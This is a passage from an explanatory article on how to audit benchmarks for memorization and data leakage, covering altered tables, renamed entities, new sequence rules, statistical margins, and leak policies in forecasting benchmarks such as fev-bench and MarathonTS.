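New outcomes arrive slowly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted to forecast monthly series 18 months ahead, as is usual, but only eight complete months of 2026 had passed. Yes-or-no forecasts take even longer to judge. An evaluator needs about 780 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from one who guesses. One monthly indicator would take 65 years to produce that many, and sixteen would take about four years. Adding more shares or weather stations provides fewer independent outcomes than it seems to, because a single market fall or cold spell affects many of them at once.

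A short test period may also be unusual. All of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's forecasts started on 1 January 2026, so their hourly tests covered only the first two days of the year. One of those days was a public holiday, when electricity use is rarely typical. Theta ranked first on Danish electricity, but it might not in an ordinary week. Repeating the forecasts from many starting dates would help, but it would require waiting longer for new data.

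The results also become outdated. Meyer and colleagues argue that the test period must begin after the training data of the newest model in a comparison ends, so each new model moves the start date forward. Data from early 2026 can't serve as a post-release test of a model released that autumn, and developers may train the next model on it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore published programs to download current data, rather than publishing a fixed test file.

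Older models can also drop out of later comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues tested their reworded LiveCodeBench problems, they left out Gemini 1.5 and a DeepSeek model because the developers had stopped supporting them.

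## How would one audit a benchmark of stock tables, weather tables and number sequences?

Suppose that an evaluator has a benchmark with 1,000 questions about stock tables, 1,000 about weather tables and 1,000 number sequences. Each table question has its own table, and every item has eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5%. A model gets 90% of each kind right. By changing one feature of the items at a time, the evaluator can estimate how much of that score depends on memory. (The benchmark, the model and its scores are invented for illustration. The results of named studies are real.)

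### Removing the table

The simplest test is to delete the table and ask the question anyway. The prompt must require the model to choose an option, even if it is guessing, because a refusal doesn't show what it has memorized. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, asked six models about American company filings without supplying any figures. The models declined every time, as the instructions allowed, but they may still have memorized some of the figures.

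A model can score above 12.5% without having memorized the records, because it can use typical weather or prices to rule out some options. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline that uses only typical values. A program could simulate thousands of price histories with the share's usual level and volatility, then choose the option that is correct in the most simulations. For weather, it could do the same with the town's usual temperatures for each date.

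| Illustrative scores | Stock tables | Weather tables |
|---|---|---|
| With the table | 90% | 90% |
| Without the table | 24% | 31% |
| Baseline that knows only typical values | 15% | 30% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Without the table, the model does no better on weather questions than a program that uses climate data. On stock questions it beats the baseline by 9 points, so it has probably memorised some of the records. But the answer options may also contain clues. If the evaluator made the wrong options by adding small amounts to the right answer or subtracting them from it, the right answer will tend to be near the middle. The evaluator can measure the effect of these clues by asking the same kinds of questions about invented companies, again without the table.

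If the model has memorized the answers to a share m of the stock questions and matches the baseline on the rest, then m + (1 − m) × 0.15 = 0.24, so m is about 11%. How much this raised the 90% score depends on which answers the model memorized. If they are a random selection, the model would have scored 88.8% without memorization, which therefore added about 1 point. If they are all answers the model could not have calculated, memorization added about 11 points.

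Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, removed the tables from two public benchmarks. The larger models they tested answered 36% of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly with the table and 6% without it. For tables from financial reports, the figures were 33% and 1%. The models had to write out the exact answer, so guessing would hardly have helped. Newer models may have memorized more of these benchmarks.

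Removing the table may also remove clues that would have helped the model recall the answer. To check for this, the evaluator can keep the table and blank out only the figures that determine the answer. When Bhandari and colleagues removed just the correct answer from the Wikipedia tables, the larger models scored 7%, so the rest of the table gave them little help.

### Changing the decisive figures

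A stronger test for a question such as "On which day did the share have its highest closing price?" keeps the company and dates but changes the figures so that the table contradicts the real record.

| Day | Real closing price | Altered closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 June | 41.20 | 44.85 |
| Tuesday 4 June | 42.10 | 42.10 |
| Wednesday 5 June | 44.85 | 41.20 |
| Thursday 6 June | 43.00 | 43.00 |
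| Friday 7 June | 42.60 | 42.60 |

The right answer is Wednesday for the real table and Monday for the altered one. Swapping two days' closing prices leaves the arithmetic equally hard. The evaluator should also swap the opening, high and low prices for those days, or the closing price might be above the day's high. The prompt should include an instruction to rely on the table, since it would otherwise be reasonable for the model to correct an apparent error.

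The evaluator then sorts the answers into three classes.

| Illustrative results | Right for the altered table | Right only for the real record | Wrong for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stock questions | 850 | 60 | 90 |
| 1,000 weather questions | 890 | 15 | 95 |

An answer that is correct for the altered table shows that the model used the table, even if it also trained on the real record. An answer that is correct only for the real record suggests that the model relied on memory instead of the table, but it could also be an ordinary mistake. The other six wrong options give an estimate of how often the model makes such mistakes. On weather questions, the model chose those six options 95 times, or about 16 times each, so the 15 answers that match the real record look like ordinary mistakes. On stock questions, it chose the six options 15 times each but the real answer 60 times. Memory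 probably produced about 45 of those 60 answers.

An answer that is wrong for both may be an ordinary mistake. Memorization can also cause such errors, for example if the model uses one of the real prices from memory in a longer calculation.

Counting questions need more care. If a share closed above its opening price on 47 days in the real table and 48 in the altered one, a model that reads the altered table but misses one of those days will seem to have remembered the real answer. The evaluator should change enough rows to make the two answers differ widely.

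The size of the change may matter too. *ClashEval* (2024) paired more than 1,200 questions with documents in which the answers had errors ranging from subtle to extreme. A model might accept a closing price of 9.97 in place of 9.79 but treat 979 as a misprint.

### Published tests with contradictory tables

Researchers have used altered tables for several years. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes swapping values between tables based on Wikipedia, because the models of the time might already have learned the facts in them. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced the answers in Wikipedia tables with others of the same type, the larger models' accuracy fell from 36% to 21%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the questions differed, since the altered set left out those whose answers did not appear in the table.

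In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested newer models on football data. They changed facts such as players' birth dates, clubs' stadiums and countries' capitals, then asked 214 questions about the real tables and 214 matching questions about the altered ones. Some questions required reading one row, others required following a link between tables, and the hardest required sorting, comparing or counting records from several tables.

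| Model | One row: real | Altered | Linked tables: real | Altered | Several steps: real | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 84.8% | 77.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% | 96.7% | 89.9% | 69.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% |

All three models could read an altered fact from a single row, but did worse when they had to combine facts. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many of the changed answers relied on real-world facts that contradicted the table, but they have not yet counted how many wrong answers match the real record or tested the models without tables. They also filled in the blanks in the two versions of each question separately, so matching questions may concern different players or clubs, which may explain some of the difference.

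Du and Tang found almost no effect with company accounts. They changed the relevant figures in 99 questions about quantities such as net income and the ratio of liabilities to assets, and six models followed the altered figures 99.7% of the time. When the researchers added the real figures as decoys, labelled with another period, unit or business segment, accuracy was still 99.5%.

One reason for the different results may be that models know the capital of France much better than a company's liabilities in a particular year. Another is that Du and Tang gave models the relevant facts, with or without decoys, whereas Wang and Liu's models had to find and combine rows. A stock benchmark resembles Du and Tang's study in subject and Wang and Liu's in difficulty, so neither result can replace an audit of the benchmark itself.

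Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, sorted wrong answers in roughly the way described above, but used Wikipedia articles instead of tables. When they kept the names and changed the figures and dates, four models repeated the real answer in an average of only about 2% to 3% of their errors. That average includes questions a model never got wrong, which count as zero. If a model made errors on only a fifth of the questions, an overall average of 3% would mean an average of 15% on the questions where it made errors. The evidence that models rarely copy the remembered answer is therefore weaker than it first appears, especially for accurate models.

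### Changing names and dates

The evaluator can also do the reverse, keeping every figure and replacing the names and dates. The calculation stays the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in score. In a stock table, the evaluator invents a company name and moves the dates back 28 years to preserve the days of the week, so Monday 3 June 2024 becomes Monday 3 June 1996. In a weather table, the evaluator changes the town and the year but keeps the day and month, because July temperatures would look odd in January.

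Suppose the model's score on weather stays at 90% and its score on stocks falls to 88% when invented names replace the real ones. If the fall is larger than chance would produce, it suggests that familiar names were helping, but invented names may also be harder to process because they are unusual. Exchanging the names of two real companies would avoid this problem but create a conflict with what the model learned in training. If the score doesn't fall, the model may still have recognised the stock from its prices.

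Tighidet and colleagues compared the effect of changing names with that of changing figures and dates, using 400 questions whose correct answers stayed the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points with new names and by 0.6 with new figures and dates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's fell by 1.7 points with new names and by 4.5 with new figures and dates. Only the larger fall for each model was statistically significant. An audit that changed only names could have missed Qwen's dependence on familiar figures.

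Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real articles, 91.9% on articles with 80% of the names and figures replaced, and 92.3% on fully invented ones. Five of the other six models also scored slightly lower on the partly altered articles than on the fully invented ones. Mixing real and invented facts may make the questions a little harder than pure invention does, but these differences were all under 1 point and could be chance.

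### New parameters and new rules for sequences

A number sequence has no table to remove, but the evaluator can change its numbers or its rule. In the sequence 4, 14, 44, 134, for example, each number is three times the previous one, plus 2, so the next is 404.

| Version | Example | Next number | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 14, 44, 134 (multiply by 3, add 2) | 404 | 90% |
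| New parameters | 5, 19, 75, 299 (multiply by 4, subtract 1) | 1195 | 89% |
| New rule | 13, 17, 25, 32, 37 (add the digits of the last number to it) | 47 | 55% |
| New rule, stated in the prompt | The same | 47 | 92% |

Changing a sequence's parameters makes a memorised answer useless, but a model can still benefit from having practised the same type of rule. The score of 89% suggests that the model isn't just repeating stored sequences. But as with renumbered word problems, a strong model could have memorised many of the originals and still score only a point lower on the new versions.

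The new rules test whether the model can discover a pattern that it has not practised. The model scores 92% when the prompt states the rule, so it must be failing to find the rule, not to do the arithmetic. It could fail because it trained on the benchmark's usual rules or because the new ones are harder for everyone. The evaluator could ask people to solve both sets. If they do equally well, difficulty is a less likely explanation. The evaluator also has to check that no familiar rule leads to one of the other answer options.

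GSM8K+, the set of word problems with redefined arithmetic from Senatorov and colleagues, also includes its rules in the prompts. Each operation is a new combination of its two numbers, such as a multiple of one plus a multiple of the other. Given two worked examples, four small models got between 11% and 29% of the problems right. They also had to write each solution as a computational graph, a structured list of steps for a program to run, so the low scores reflect their ability to use this format as well as to follow new rules.

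### How many items are enough?

Some of these differences could be chance. If a model scores p on one version and q on another, with n independent items in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n].

When both scores are around 90%, the margin is 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 items per version and 8.3 points with 100, so the stock score's fall from 90% to 88% after the names were changed is within the margin at either size. On Wang and Liu's 74 hardest questions, the same formula gives a margin of about 15 points for GPT-5.4-Mini, whose score fell by 19, clearly more than chance. Gemini's margin is about 9 points and its score fell by 5, so its fall could be due to chance.

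Matched pairs narrow the margin. Some questions are harder than others, and a model that fails a hard question in one version will often fail it in the other. Comparing the two versions of each question removes this shared difficulty. If b is the share of questions that the model gets right only in the original version and c the share it gets right only in the altered one, the margin is

1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n].

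Suppose that, of the 1,000 stock questions, the model answers 40 correctly only with the original names and 20 correctly only with the new names. Then b is 0.04, c is 0.02 and the margin is 1.5 points, so the same 2-point fall is now statistically significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing when comparing two models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies when comparing one model's results on two versions of the questions.

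A real drop equal to the margin would still go undetected about half the time. The evaluator needs more items to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop. The right-hand column below assumes that c stays at 0.02, as in the example, so the model gains 20 questions in every 1,000 whatever the size of the drop.

| Drop from 90% | Items per version, unpaired | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,840 | 1,170 |
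| 3 points | 1,770 | 600 |
| 5 points | 680 | 275 |
| 10 points | 200 | 100 |

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, but benchmarks often include many questions about the same table. A model that misreads the table's columns may get all of those questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times as large after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage. Suppose the 1,000 stock questions shared 20 tables and the results for questions on the same table had a correlation of 0.1. The unpaired margin would grow from 2.6 to 6.4 points, as if there were only about 170 questions. Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole articles to account for this problem when they calculated their margins.

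Many evaluators overlook such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. An audit also involves many comparisons, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates the number of items needed, including when difficulty is shared between versions.

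### How forecasting benchmarks handle known leaks

Sometimes the evaluator already knows that a model trained on the data. In *MarathonTS*, Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared methods of generating long artificial time series, including pretrained forecasting models. They checked the published descriptions of each model's training data, and the data itself where it was public. They excluded a model from the comparison on a dataset if it had trained on the same data, or on the same object at other stations, in other years or at another resolution. They kept it if only the general phenomenon was the same.

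This rule excludes Chronos from the results for a set of electricity records that it trained on and for a related dataset of Beijing air pollution. It excludes TimesFM 3.0 from the results for three datasets, including Bitcoin prices. Timestral is included on every dataset because its developers have not listed all the real data they used. The rule therefore favors developers who disclose less.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) relies on developers to report which of its 100 forecasting tasks overlap with a model's training data. It replaces the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest model without any overlap when the benchmark was released. Moirai-2.0 had substitute scores on 28% of the tasks and TimesFM-2.5 on 10%. Dropping a task for one model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping it for all of them would shrink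 the benchmark with each new leak.

The substitution discourages developers from training on the tasks, but it also gives the developer of a strong model a reason not to report an overlap. The definition of overlap is also narrower than in MarathonTS. Training on hourly electricity demand would not count as a leak for a daily demand task, even though anyone can calculate the daily figures from the hourly ones.

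Shchur and colleagues considered withholding the test data, but objected that organisers would have to limit submissions and that researchers could not see which series their models forecast badly. Waiting for new data avoids leaks but takes months. They see both approaches as useful additions to a public benchmark, but think the public benchmark suits model development better.

Neither benchmark's rule would work well for the hypothetical benchmark. Developers rarely publish a list of a language model's training data, and a strict rule about related data could exclude a model trained on much of the web from almost every stock question.

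### Withheld answers, marker strings and regeneration

Withholding only the answers does little to protect questions that come with a table, because anyone who has the table and the question can write a short program to find the answer. They can also solve a sequence if its rule is clear. The evaluator would have to withhold the questions as well, but testing a model that runs on a company's own servers would still reveal them to that company. Submission limits matter because a developer with unlimited attempts could change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises.

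A marker string, also called a canary, is a long random code that the evaluator puts in every benchmark file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. Tighidet and colleagues include one in each row of their dataset, so a copied row keeps its marker unless the person copying it removes that column. A model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, but failing to reproduce it proves little. Markers are easy to add, but they work only if developers look for them. They also can't protect the source data, because the same share prices appear on many websites without a marker.

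Regenerating the tables and sequences for each test gives better protection. Memorising real records or old answers does not help a model when the prices, questions and sequences are new. A model can still be trained on the templates, so the evaluator should also keep some templates and rules private. Artificial prices may lack the gaps and sudden jumps of real ones, so it makes sense to keep some real tables in the test and alter them.

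A forecasting test needs new outcomes as well as new inputs. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) insert faults such as a sudden shock or missing readings into real series, and can produce new combinations for each test run. They point out that a model that has memorised the clean series has not seen the faulty version. But the correct forecast is still the real future of the clean series, so a model that recognises the series despite the fault could recall the answer. Ruling this out for real series requires data from after the model's release.
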